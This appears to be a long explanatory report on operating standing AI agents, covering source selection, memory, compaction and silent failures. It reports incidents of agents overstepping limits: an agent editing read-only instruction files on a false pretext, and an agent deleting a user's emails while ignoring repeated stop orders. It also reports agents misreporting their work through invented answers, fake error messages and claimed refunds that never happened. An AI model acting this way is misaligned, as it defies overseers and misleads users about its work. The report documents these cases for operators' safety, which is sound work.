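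Agents may be less reliable for operators who work in other languages. Suzgun and colleagues found that the chatbots were 79% accurate on Hindi questions, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, and cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

One approach is to limit the agent to a fixed list of sources. ChatEurope (2026), a chatbot run by a group of European media companies, answers only from its partners' articles and received nearly 89,700 messages in its first 16 months. Its team says this works as long as the articles contain the answer. But general questions tend to retrieve articles from the wrong period, so a digest prompt should state exact dates instead of asking for "recent" news. The agent will also miss anything reported only by outlets that aren't on the list.

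An outlet's name is becoming a weaker sign of quality. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated, mostly without disclosure and especially at small local papers. *NewsBench* (2026) scores AI answers by sorting the sources they cite into six types, from "primary" to "informal", and flagging state-controlled media. This method would catch an agent that relied on company blogs, but it would presumably still count a machine-written article in a local newspaper as journalism. The charity's rule about linking to the original ruling or statute helps, especially if the agent must also mark a legal claim as unconfirmed when it can't find either.

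### Stories the reader never sees

Checking each sentence of a digest against its source does not reveal which stories the agent left out. Studies of news monitoring can have the same weakness. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) describes a system that processed a week of Google Alerts for a reporter who covers how newsrooms use AI. The system extracted 274 possible leads from 89 articles, and the reporter checked 20 of them. The model tended to overrate vague leads and underrate those with practical effects. This is useful evidence about the model's judgement, but the leads could not include any story that Google Alerts never delivered.

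To estimate how much a digest misses, somebody has to compile a list of relevant stories without looking at the digest. The charity could pick ten days at random from the past three months. For each day, an adviser would go through court websites, government announcements and two specialist newsletters, and write down every story that meets the digest's criteria. The adviser would open the digests only after finishing the lists.

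Suppose the adviser finds 40 stories and the digests contain 28 of them:

- Share found: 28 / 40 = 70%
- Share missed: 12 / 40 = 30%

With only 40 stories, the true share found could plausibly be between about 55% and 82%. This estimate is precise enough to show that the digest can't replace the newsletters, but not to show whether last week's new prompt improved it by five points.

The adviser's list will have gaps as well. If the digests contained 35 relevant stories in total, seven of them were missing from the list. The overlap then gives a rough estimate of how many relevant stories there were:

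estimated total = stories on the list × relevant stories in the digests / stories in both = 40 × 35 / 28 = 50

The adviser and the agent together found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 stories. The estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50, so they probably both missed about three. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. It assumes that the two searches are independent. If the agent and the adviser read the same newsletters, they will tend to miss the same stories, and the estimate will be too low.

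The charity would benefit from sorting the 12 missed stories by cause. The agent may have never fetched five of them, read and rejected six, and merged one with a different case. More sources would fix the first problem, clearer criteria would fix the second, and a stricter merging rule would fix the third. The charity can sort the stories only if the software keeps the headlines the agent rejected. *ORACLE* stores the articles it filters out because the university's interests may change, and a similar record would help the charity.

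The sample should include days on which the adviser found nothing. If the digest still offered four stories on those days, it was padding.

Pulse chooses different cards for each person, so a user can't check them against someone else's list. They can still write down for a week what they wish they had known each morning, and compare those notes with the cards. Ten days is too short a sample to show much about how the digest handles rare events. If missing a Supreme Court ruling would do real damage, the charity should keep its subscription to the court's own email alerts, however good the digest becomes.

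## How does an agent remember and update what it knows between runs?

An agent can correct Monday's digest on Wednesday only if it has a stored record of what Monday's digest contained. The housing charity's agents would need to store at least five kinds of state, and each kind calls for different treatment when something changes:

| Kind of state | Example | When something changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
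| Facts | A tribunal ordered a landlord to repay three times the deposit | A newer fact replaces the old one, which stays on file |
| Preferences | Staff don't want commercial leases in the digest | Staff change it, and the agent doesn't guess from one remark |
| Open commitments | Check on Friday whether the landlord has appealed | The agent closes the item once it has done it |
| Permissions | The agent may write to the staff channel until 31 March | Only the operator can extend it |
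| Past actions | Monday's digest gave the wrong amount | Nobody edits the entry, and a correction becomes a new one |

Many agents keep all five as lines in the same text files, where one kind can turn into another. Ding and colleagues describe a shopping agent whose user likes a fast checkout. Over many conversations, that preference becomes permission to buy without asking.

### Text files that the agent rereads

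The simplest form of memory is a text file such as OpenClaw's MEMORY.md. It contains only what has been written to it, and outdated lines look the same as current ones.

An agent shouldn't rely on its notes for information it can look up. Canadian Web Hosting, a company that rents out servers, published an account of its first three weeks with Atlas, an OpenClaw agent that runs every hour to write internal reports. Atlas's memory file, MEMORY.md, listed 27 reports as awaiting review days after the company had received them, so Atlas kept trying to produce them again. The company now makes Atlas start every run by checking the live system for the number of finished and pending items.

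Atlas also edited its own instructions. Two of its files were labeled read-only, to be changed only by one named employee, but Atlas changed both. In one, it altered the formatting rules on the grounds that a template system now handled the styling, but no such system existed. The changes to the other file were mostly improvements.

This account comes from one operator, a company that sells servers for running such agents, and it published no logs, but the account is plausible. According to *Agents Unleashed*, OpenClaw lets both the agent and the user edit these files. A "read-only" label doesn't prevent edits, because it is just more text for the model to read. MJ Rathbun's operator suspected a similar drift. The company's remedy was to remove the agent's write access to the files through operating system permissions and to compare the live files with saved copies. It also locked MEMORY.md,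 so Atlas can't add lasting facts there without a person's help. An operator who wants the agent to keep learning needs a separate file that it can write to.

### Search over stored notes

Once the notes no longer fit in the context window, the software has to pick out the relevant ones. Keyword search looks for matching words. Embedding search turns each note into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the notes closest to the question. The agent doesn't see notes that the search leaves out. The agent can also lose track of the order of events, because "the office will close" and "the office will not close" are both good matches for a question about the office closing.

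In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested this on 892 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a player belongs to. Every version of that fact names the same player, so a search based on similarity doesn't favor the current one. Murshed compared a system that kept every version with a more selective one. Both ranked the same statement first for every test question. Yet when the statements showed no dates, the accuracy of the final answers differed by 29.5 points with one model and 65.6 points with another, presumably because outdated versions further down the list misled the models. An operator who checks only the top search result would miss this problem.

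Some systems also adjust how easily the search finds a note. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls this "refreshing" rather than "updating" because the note's content stays the same. One method is to make notes easier to find if the agent uses them often. But with news, a claim the agent has used every day for a month might then outrank this morning's correction.

### Structured records

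A structured record has named fields, such as "hearing date: 14 May". When a new value arrives, the software can replace the old one, so the record holds only one hearing date. The record leaves out any information that doesn't fit a field, and the old value is lost unless the software keeps a history.

A memory system also has to extract facts from ordinary text. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) replaced hand-written extraction rules with a language model. The agent's success rate on IT tasks that required several facts then fell from 100% to 40%, because the model missed facts that the rules had caught.

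The software must also recognize when two notes concern the same thing. When Murshed removed the shared wording that linked statements to a fact, the systems' scores for returning the current version of the fact fell by tens of points. Matching different names for the same person or thing, both when storing notes and when searching them, recovered most of the loss.

### Compaction

Compaction summarizes a conversation that has outgrown the context window. It can happen in the middle of a job, and the summary may leave out an instruction.

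In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshots show that she asked what it was doing, then told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. It kept running commands to delete old messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

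The incident is well documented, but reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted her entire inbox, while the summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds.

According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary dropped her instruction. This fits how compaction works, but it is her own interpretation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed something. A lost instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. Perhaps the software didn't pass them to the model until it had finished what it was doing.

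The same job had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but a small inbox may never fill the context window, so it was a poor test of compaction. An operator should test with as much data as the agent will handle in real use, and put lasting rules in the standing instructions rather than in the chat.

Compaction caused less harm at Canadian Web Hosting, where Atlas restarted research it had already finished and wrote duplicate drafts. The company then switched on an OpenClaw setting that prompts the agent to save its progress to a file before compaction. The prompt covers the number of completed and pending tasks, the last task and the next step, but not restrictions that a user has set in the chat. After Yue's experience, an operator should probably add those.

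### Periodic consolidation

Some systems also rewrite their stored notes periodically, for example every night, to merge duplicates and update facts. OpenAI calls its version "Dreaming". *Supersede* (Vedant Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figure that its memory now handles outdated information correctly 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024. OpenAI has not released the test behind it.

When an agent consolidates its notes, it can lose exact dates and names, and the conditions under which a lesson applies. It often loses sources too. If it merges notes from five newspapers into one sentence, it may no longer be able to tell which newspaper reported what.

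### One claim over four runs

Suppose the charity's news agent follows a story about the council's housing office, and each morning's run finds something new:

| Run | What the agent finds |
| --- | --- |
| Monday | A newspaper reports that the office will close on 1 June |
| Tuesday | The newspaper changes the closing date to 1 July |
| Wednesday | The council denies that it has decided to close the office |
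| Thursday | The newspaper corrects its story: from 1 July, the office will see people by appointment only |

On Friday, an adviser asks the agent whether the office is closing. The answer depends on how the agent stored the four findings:

| Method | What is in memory on Friday | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Append each finding, without dates | All four notes | "Yes, apparently on 1 July, though the council denies it" |
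| Overwrite the previous finding | Only Thursday's note | "No. From 1 July it will see people by appointment only" |
| Keep dated records that mark what they replace | All four notes, with their dates and links | "No. From 1 July it will see people by appointment only. Our digests on Monday and Tuesday wrongly reported that it would close" |

Appending fails here because the first three notes are about closing and the fourth is about appointments. A search for "closing" may return only the first three. Even if it returns all four, the model has no dates to order them by.

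Overwriting takes very little work and gives a correct answer on Friday. But on Wednesday evening, the only note would have been the council's denial, with no record of the newspaper's report. A denial disputes a claim without replacing it, and an agent that treats a denial as a replacement will always accept the most recent statement. The agent also can't tell the adviser that two digests were wrong, because it no longer has the old claim.

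The third method needs records like these:

| No. | Day | Source | Claim | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Monday | Newspaper | Closes on 1 June | Replaced by 2 |
| 2 | Tuesday | Newspaper | Closes on 1 July | Disputed by 3, replaced by 4 |
| 3 | Wednesday | Council | No decision to close | Current |
| 4 | Thursday | Newspaper | By appointment only from 1 July | Current |

This takes more storage, which is cheap, but the agent must also link related records, and it can make mistakes. If it misses that Thursday's article is about the same office, records 2 and 4 both stay current. Giving each story its own number reduces this risk. The extra work seems worthwhile for anything the charity passes on to tenants.

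Murshed found that three memory products, Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem, handle replacement differently. An operator can learn a lot about a product by storing four notes like these in it and asking the Friday question.

### Does memory help?

Mishra and Mishra tested memory on simulated jobs in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session a user mentions a fact, such as an agreed refund, and in a later session the agent needs it to use a tool correctly. In the hardest tasks, the fact changes in between. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and cheaper model:

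| Memory | Success when the fact had changed (range over the three jobs) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| Full transcripts of all earlier sessions | 95–100% |
| Structured fact store | 75–100% |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 70–100% |
| Fact store plus search | 50–80% |
| Search alone | 35–70% |

Memory clearly helps when a task depends on an earlier session. Keeping transcripts, the crudest method, did best because they preserved the order of events, which let the model identify the latest value. Adding search to the fact store worsened its results because the search returned values the store had replaced.

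However, each series had only four to six sessions. The transcripts of a three-month job would either not fit in the context window or be very expensive to reread at every run. Full transcripts also did less well on support tasks that combined several facts, where the agent succeeded only 60% of the time. On simple support tasks, full transcripts cost $0.00126 per session, compared with $0.00066 for the fact store and $0.00046 without memory, prices so low that reliability matters more than cost.

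An agent can also fail to use the right note when it has it. In 55 of the search tests, the text the agent received included the current value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The true number is probably a little higher, since a manual check showed that the automatic count missed some cases. The overall pattern held in later runs with other models. Search ranged from 30% to 95%, while the fact store and the summaries stayed at 70% or above.

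Patel tested an agent that read conversations one at a time, rewrote a note of at most 300 characters after each, and then answered questions about facts that had changed. On 78 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 92% when it could see the full conversations and 77% with only its notes. When asked where a woman named Rachel had moved, it said it had no information about her.

With GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two conversations to about 48. Allowing 24 times as much space for notes showed no benefit, but the test had only 25 questions and could easily have missed a gain of 20 points. That is too little evidence for Patel's conclusion that the length of the history matters and the size of the memory doesn't. Training seems to help somewhat. A small open model went from 7 correct answers out of 78 to 13 after practising on artificial examples, though this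 result comes from a single training run.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models and six memory agents on conversations that span weeks to months, and subtracted points for answers that relied on outdated information. The systems often reused facts that no longer held, and the memory agents did only marginally better.

The hardest updates are those that nobody states. Suppose the charity's agent has a note to send urgent posts to Tom, the duty adviser, and then reads a message about Tom's farewell party. It has to infer that the note is out of date. *STALE* (2026) tests such cases with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. Models that recognized an outdated memory didn't always act on the new information. They also did badly when the question itself assumed the old fact, as in "What should I send Tom today?", or when one change made several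 other notes invalid. The charity can't rely on its agent to catch all of these changes, so someone should review the agent's notes whenever staff or procedures change.

### What repeated rewriting does to notes

A standing agent may rewrite its notes hundreds of times. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, then gave it the correct solutions and let it write general lessons from them. The model still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the puzzles, but when it revised them after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round.

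They then looked for the cause by limiting what the model could do to its notes, in a longer test with 400 steps:

| How the agent handled its notes | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records of its attempts | 76.6% |

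Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but in these figures, forbidding it gained only about 7 points. Also hiding the old notes gained another 20. The model seems to have done more harm by basing new lessons on old mistakes than by editing the text. Deleting notes also helped. In a simulated web shop, removing one bad note raised the success rate because it had led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now".

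Keeping raw records was also hard to beat in other tests. On household tasks in a simulated home, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with the full records of earlier tasks. With methods that turned those records into lessons, it succeeded 58% to 85% of the time. Lessons worked better than the full records in a few comparisons, including one with Claude Haiku 4.5 on everyday app tasks.

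The decline came later with stronger models, but it still happened. When agents managed their own notes, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still higher than without notes.

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long, and rewrote its memory every night under a size limit. It then answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14% when its memory held only the most recent messages up to the same limit.

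The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Zou compared rewriting with discarding most of the text, while Zhang and colleagues compared it with keeping everything. Zou's agent also rewrote its memory only ten times and stored personal facts, which are probably easier to preserve than general lessons about puzzles. Zou's study covers one model and three conversation histories.

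Zou also corrupted some of the messages before each rewrite. The model recognized passages from *Moby-Dick* as out of place and left them out, but it stored plausible wrong details as fact, even when another message contained the right value. When 40% of messages contained such errors, it answered only 40% of the questions that still had an intact source, compared with 75% under normal conditions. An agent that reads forums and news sites will meet plausible errors far more often than random text, and some may be deliberate.

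An operator can combine the lessons of both studies. The software keeps the raw log of every run on disk, where the agent can't change it, and the agent loads only a short set of notes. Every few weeks, the agent writes new notes from the log instead of revising the old ones. This uses more tokens than a nightly edit, but mistakes in the old notes need not carry over into the new ones.

### From writing a note to undoing it

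Ding and colleagues divide the life of a stored item into ten stages. They also recorded which stages each of the 435 works in their survey deals with, and one work can count for several:

| Stage | In the charity's digest | Works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | The agent reads about a tribunal ruling | 68 |
| Write | It notes the ruling, with the source and date | 200 |
| Validate | The software checks the source before the note takes effect | 87 |
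| Organize | The agent files the note with others on deposits | 128 |
| Retrieve | A later run fetches the note | 269 |
| Act | The agent uses it in a digest and records that it did | 141 |
| Update | A correction replaces the amount, and the old note stays on file | 127 |
| Forget | Staff ask it to delete a tenant's name, and the software also removes it from summaries and copies | 66 |
| Audit | An adviser traces which notes led to a wrong digest | 88 |
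| Rollback | The charity reverses what followed from a bad note | 27 |

Researchers have therefore worked much more on storing and finding information than on removing it or repairing the damage it causes. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it took. Ding and colleagues don't present their counts as a census, and the counts depend on how they searched and sorted the literature. But most of their searches looked for work on control and recovery, so the imbalance is unlikely to result from their overlooking it.

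Rollback may be rare because agents seldom need it, since a user can simply replace a stored preference that is wrong. Ding and colleagues accept replacement for disposable information but not for notes that lead to actions. The charity can restore Tuesday's notes from a backup, but it can't unsend the emails that the agent wrote on Wednesday because of them. It can only send corrections, which requires knowing which emails relied on which note.

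Forgetting is similarly difficult. If the agent mentions a tenant in a weekly summary and staff later delete the original note, the tenant's name remains in the summary. A log that nobody can change makes this worse, because it preserves what the tenant wants removed. An operator who keeps raw logs needs a procedure for removing personal details from them.

Ding and colleagues propose six questions to ask about any stored item. For the note "Email urgent posts to Tom", they would be:

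- **Authority:** who allowed this note to influence what the agent does, and does that permission still hold?
- **Scope:** does it apply only to the forum job, or also to the digest?
- **Mutability:** who can change it, and does it expire?
- **Provenance:** did it come from the manager, or did the agent infer it from a chat and then summarize it twice?
- **Recoverability:** if the note is wrong, can staff find the emails that went to Tom after he left?
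- **Actionability:** is it background information, a preference, or an instruction that makes the agent send something?

Of the 435 surveyed works, 72 address authority, fewer than for any other question. Authority is also what a plain text file handles worst, because the manager's lines look the same as the agent's. The charity could keep two files, one that only staff can edit and one for the agent's own notes, and tell the agent to take instructions only from the first. The note about Tom would then go in the staff file, with a date for someone to confirm it.

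## How do repeated runs fail without anyone noticing?

An agent that fails in one run out of a hundred sounds reliable, but an hourly job runs 168 times a week. If *p* is the chance that a run fails and *n* is the number of runs, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An hourly job that fails on 1% of runs (*p* = 0.01, *n* = 168) has a 1 − 0.99^168, or about 82%, chance of failing at least once in a week. A daily digest with the same failure rate has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 days. Reducing the hourly job's weekly chance to 5% would require an agent that fails only once in about 3,300 runs.

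The formula assumes that failures are independent, but often they aren't. For example, an expired password stops every run until somebody renews it. Suppose 1% of hourly runs still fail overall, but each fault stops 24 runs in a row. A fault then starts about once every 100 days, and only about 8% of weeks contain a failed run, but each fault stops the agent for a whole day. The housing charity's forum agent can catch up after a missed hour, but after a missed day a tenant's hearing may be over.

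The usual precautions also don't work against correlated failures. If failures are independent, one retry cuts a 1% failure rate to 0.01%, but a retry with an expired password fails again. A second agent that checks the first doesn't help if both use the same account. Memory is another source of correlation, since a wrong note affects every run that reads it. Ding and colleagues describe this as persistence turning short-lived problems into long-lived ones.

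Failed runs can also be hard to recognize. *WildClawBench* (2026) analyzed 300 OpenClaw runs and found that failed runs mostly produced wrong or partial output, and less often no output at all.

### Twenty-two incidents in one assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the most detailed record of such failures. Wu runs a personal assistant, built on OpenClaw, with about 40 scheduled jobs that send their results through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator looked healthy. At the time of the study, the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks.

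Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. The code is right, but its surroundings behave unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A messaging app folded every message longer than about 4,000 characters |
| B. The code relies on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
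| C. The error message disappears or loses its meaning on the way | 5 | The evening digest failed for two days with the alert "Bad Gateway", which didn't mention the cause, a used-up free quota |
| D. A model turns the error into a believable story | 4 | A model saw a list of research papers and announced a software release that never happened |
| E. Someone skipped a step, or the diagnostic tool can't see the problem | 8 | A finished and tested daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

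Older software has all of these problems except those in class D. A traditional program that receives an error instead of data usually crashes or produces obvious nonsense, while a language model can turn the error into good prose.

### The invented "platform crisis"

Every night, one of Wu's jobs looked through about 290 notes for connections worth reporting. One night it reported a crisis at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. There was no such crisis. The report came about in six steps:

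1. Text from a web page contained a malformed character, half of a two-part code of the kind used for emoji.
2. The program that was writing a request to the model broke off at this character, so the request was incomplete.
3. The next program rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function wrote this message to the channel for data instead of the one for errors, and the job saved it as if it were a finding from the notes.
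5. A second model call, whose task was to connect the findings, received the error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu attributes nearly every incident to a trigger that starts the failure, an amplifier that spreads it, and a concealer that hides it. Here the trigger was the malformed character and the amplifier was the mixing of log messages with data. The failure stayed hidden because every program finished normally and the result looked like any other digest.

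Wu's most important repair was sending the log messages to the error channel, which meant changing a few characters in one line. Removing the malformed character alone would have done little, because any other error could have taken the same route. Wu traces every recurring failure in the study to a repair that dealt only with the trigger. For example, Wu added a missing line of code to one script, and two days later an automated tool copied the same omission into eight others.

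Another invented story began with a real alert, which the system had saved in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task, and it told the user to change a security setting on the computer.

### Thirteen hours without a reply

The shortest silence in Wu's summary lasted 13 hours and involved HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist that OpenClaw's old heartbeat read. After dealing with an alert, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in this file, apparently treating it as an ordinary notes file. But text in the file switched on the heartbeat rules, and the model began to answer the user's ordinary messages with HEARTBEAT_OK, the code for "nothing to report". OpenClaw removed the code before delivery, as it normally did, which left the replies empty, so the user received no answers.

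No program had malfunctioned, so there was no error to report. Wu now blocks the agent from writing to any file that has a special function. Telling the agent not to touch the file would protect it less, as Canadian Web Hosting learned when its agent edited files labelled read-only.

### Who noticed, and what the checks were worth

Wu reports that failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. That range isn't exact, because Wu also mentions a nine-hour outage and a group of 67 checks that had tested nothing for months. The 60-day case was a backup that kept failing because macOS denied scheduled programs access to the external disk. Wu's diagnostic programs ran under the same restriction, so they returned empty lists, which the system recorded as normal even though the programs had been unable to check the disk.

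People discovered about 70% of the failures from the output, for example when a digest seemed shallow or didn't arrive. Automated tests discovered almost none, partly because Wu's incidents exclude failures that tests caught. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would.

Wu also examined whether the checks in place at the time could have caught the first 15 incidents. They could not have fully caught any of them, and would have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. By Wu's own assessment, the checks Wu added afterwards would fully or partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring, but those checks had been running for only weeks.

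Wu discovered the 67 useless checks after deliberately breaking something and getting no alarm. The charity could easily copy this test by replacing one news source's address with a false one and checking whether the next digest reports "8 of 9 sources".

Wu's percentages shouldn't be applied to other systems. They come from one assistant on one computer. Wu designed and runs the assistant and wrote the study, with Claude drafting the text and helping to write the incident reports. No independent person sorted the incidents, so another reader might have classified some differently. Wu may also read the output more attentively than most operators, which would raise the 70%. The study omits failures that nobody had found by June, so some failures may go unnoticed for longer than 60 days. The account of how each failure happened is stronger evidence than the counts, because Wu published a full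 report on every incident.

### Do other studies agree?

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar failures in a deployment with more than 100,000 agent interactions. Tasks finished without an error message, but an agent had failed to pass on information and the results were slightly worse. This too is an operator's account of their own system. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) is a more independent source. It examined 1,030 runs by programming agents built with seven frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures. The tasks were about software security, so the share of silent failures may be different for support or news.

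The usual statistics can also miss gradual changes. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) lists seven ways agents fail in production, including tools that slowly get worse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports Pandey's finding that no standard measure detects more than two of these. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of the output fell by a factor of 6.5. A digest could fail in the same way if it reported correctly on evictions every day but never mentioned repairs.

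The best controlled evidence on invented answers is from Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks with files, databases and a local web server, and made a tool fail in 2,100 runs. Between 6% and 26% of each agent's runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. The type of fault mattered more than the model:

| What went wrong | Correct answer | Invented answer | Honest failure |
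| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tool returned only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| The tool returned garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| The tool refused access | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| The database was locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The data contained no sign that rows were missing.

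These results support Wu's view that believable but bad input is the main danger. They also suggest that Wu's platform crisis needed unusual conditions. When a tool plainly refused access, the agents mostly admitted that they couldn't do the task, but in Wu's system the error messages arrived labeled as findings. The experiment used small or inexpensive models. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4, invented an answer in 5.5% of runs overall, but in 27% of runs with partial data.

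Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced the overall invention rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help with partial data (38% before, 40% after). Using a second, stronger model to supervise the agent and code to check its answers lowered the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate with partial data was still 32%. An agent can't report a gap it hasn't detected, so the software around it needs an expected amount of data to compare against. If a court's website normally lists about 30 rulings a week and today's page has four, a script can flag this before the model reads anything.

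The surrounding software also affects whether a mistake is visible. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examined cases where a model's output didn't fit the format the software expected. In LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, 18 of 23 such cases caused a crash. In CrewAI, another toolkit, the symptoms were more varied. A crash is usually better for an unattended job because it leaves an error that someone can find.

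### Agents that invent a technical problem

In Wu's incidents, a real error led to a false story, but *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes agents that reported errors when there were none. In an early deployment test at the bank JPMorgan, a user told a GPT-4o banking agent that its connection would "die" if it didn't hand over information. The agent answered with what looked like a Python error message, and did so again when the user asked whether the error was real. When the user offered a one-time password, the agent went back to normal. Rodríguez and colleagues say that no such error existed in the system.

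The researchers suspected that the agent's rules had left it no honest answer. It had to help, stay in character, keep billing data private until the user had verified their identity, and never reveal its rules. To test this, they gradually removed the honest options from a GPT-4o agent while a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. While honest options remained, the agent used them and invented no technical problems in 360 turns. After the researchers removed the billing data and forbade the agent to step out of character, it began to blame a slow "hand-off" between two computer systems that its instructions never mentioned. It invented technical problems in six of eight long sessions.

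Rodríguez and colleagues call this behaviour spontaneous, which seems too strong because their instructions had earlier allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations and hinted at this kind of excuse. They tested one older model in sessions of 60 turns, much longer than most support chats. They also report that supplying the correct balance no longer helped once the agent had invented several excuses, but they tried each version of this test only once. The study shows that the behaviour is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is in ordinary use.

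These conditions could plausibly arise in practice, though. A company might tell its support agent always to help, never to send customers elsewhere and never to discuss internal matters, and then the billing database goes down. One agent in the study, playing a compliance officer, invented nothing at the level where the other four did, because its formal role let it say "I am not authorised to comment". An operator can give every agent a similar sentence, such as "I can't do this at the moment, and a colleague will reply by tomorrow." Staff should also check any technical fault the agent reports against the software's own log, or they may spend a morning looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

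### Runs that never start, and success that never happened

A run that never starts doesn't produce an error message, so a monitor outside the agent has to check for a signal from each run and send an alert when none arrives. The monitor also has to work when the agent's own system is down. In Wu's nine-hour outage, a quiet-hours filter blocked the alerts, a monitoring program only wrote a warning to its log, and a restart script reported success without checking. Wu now sends such alerts through a separate channel.

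The next run should also cover what the failed run missed. If the forum agent reads only posts from the last hour and the three o'clock run fails, no run will ever read the posts written between two and three. If the agent instead reads everything posted since the last successful run, the four o'clock run will pick them up.

Agents sometimes report success on runs that failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 conversations from a newer version of τ-bench. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures (about 6% of all conversations) the agent told the customer it had done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. Nearly half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks were of this kind, compared with 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was solved.

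Wu is hopeful that a language model can take over some of the work of reading the output, and the one Wu uses did find real errors. But in Advani's tests, five models judged whether the agent had completed its task, and none did much better than guessing, because they took a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple program that looked at word frequencies did considerably better.

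Agents also overstate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Software should therefore count the articles in a digest.

Timing can cause the same problem even when the model makes nothing up. In *VIGIL*, Cruz (2025) examined a test agent that told the user each reminder was set as soon as it had sent the request, on average 97 seconds before the reminder system confirmed it. Every reminder in this small test eventually went through, but if one had failed, the user would already have read that it was set.

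### Actions that are safe to repeat

Suppose a support agent sends a reply to ticket 4127 and the helpdesk software doesn't respond in time. The agent can't tell whether the reply got lost or only the confirmation did. If it gives up, the customer may hear nothing, and if it tries again, the customer may get two replies. If the agent was issuing a refund, trying again could pay the customer twice.

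Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how often agents duplicate actions in 25,930 simulated episodes with tickets, emails, payments and other services. The strongest models usually checked what had happened before retrying. If the action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, they duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes. If the first request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and duplicated it in 56%. If the network delivered a request twice, which produces no error, the duplication rate was 74%. Across all models, agents that had duplicated an action reported success 90% of the time.

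An action is safe to repeat, or idempotent, if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting ticket 4127 to "waiting for customer" is safe to repeat, but adding a reply isn't. An idempotency key can make it safe. This is a label that the agent's software attaches to a request, and the receiving service carries out only one request with that label:

| Time | Without a key | With the key "4127, answer to message 3" |
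| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | The agent sends the reply and gets no confirmation | The agent sends the reply and gets no confirmation |
| 10:00:30 | It checks the ticket, finds no reply and sends it again. The helpdesk posts it | It sends the reply again with the same key. The helpdesk posts it |
| 10:01:30 | The first request arrives, and the helpdesk posts a second reply | The first request arrives, and the helpdesk ignores it because it has already used this key |

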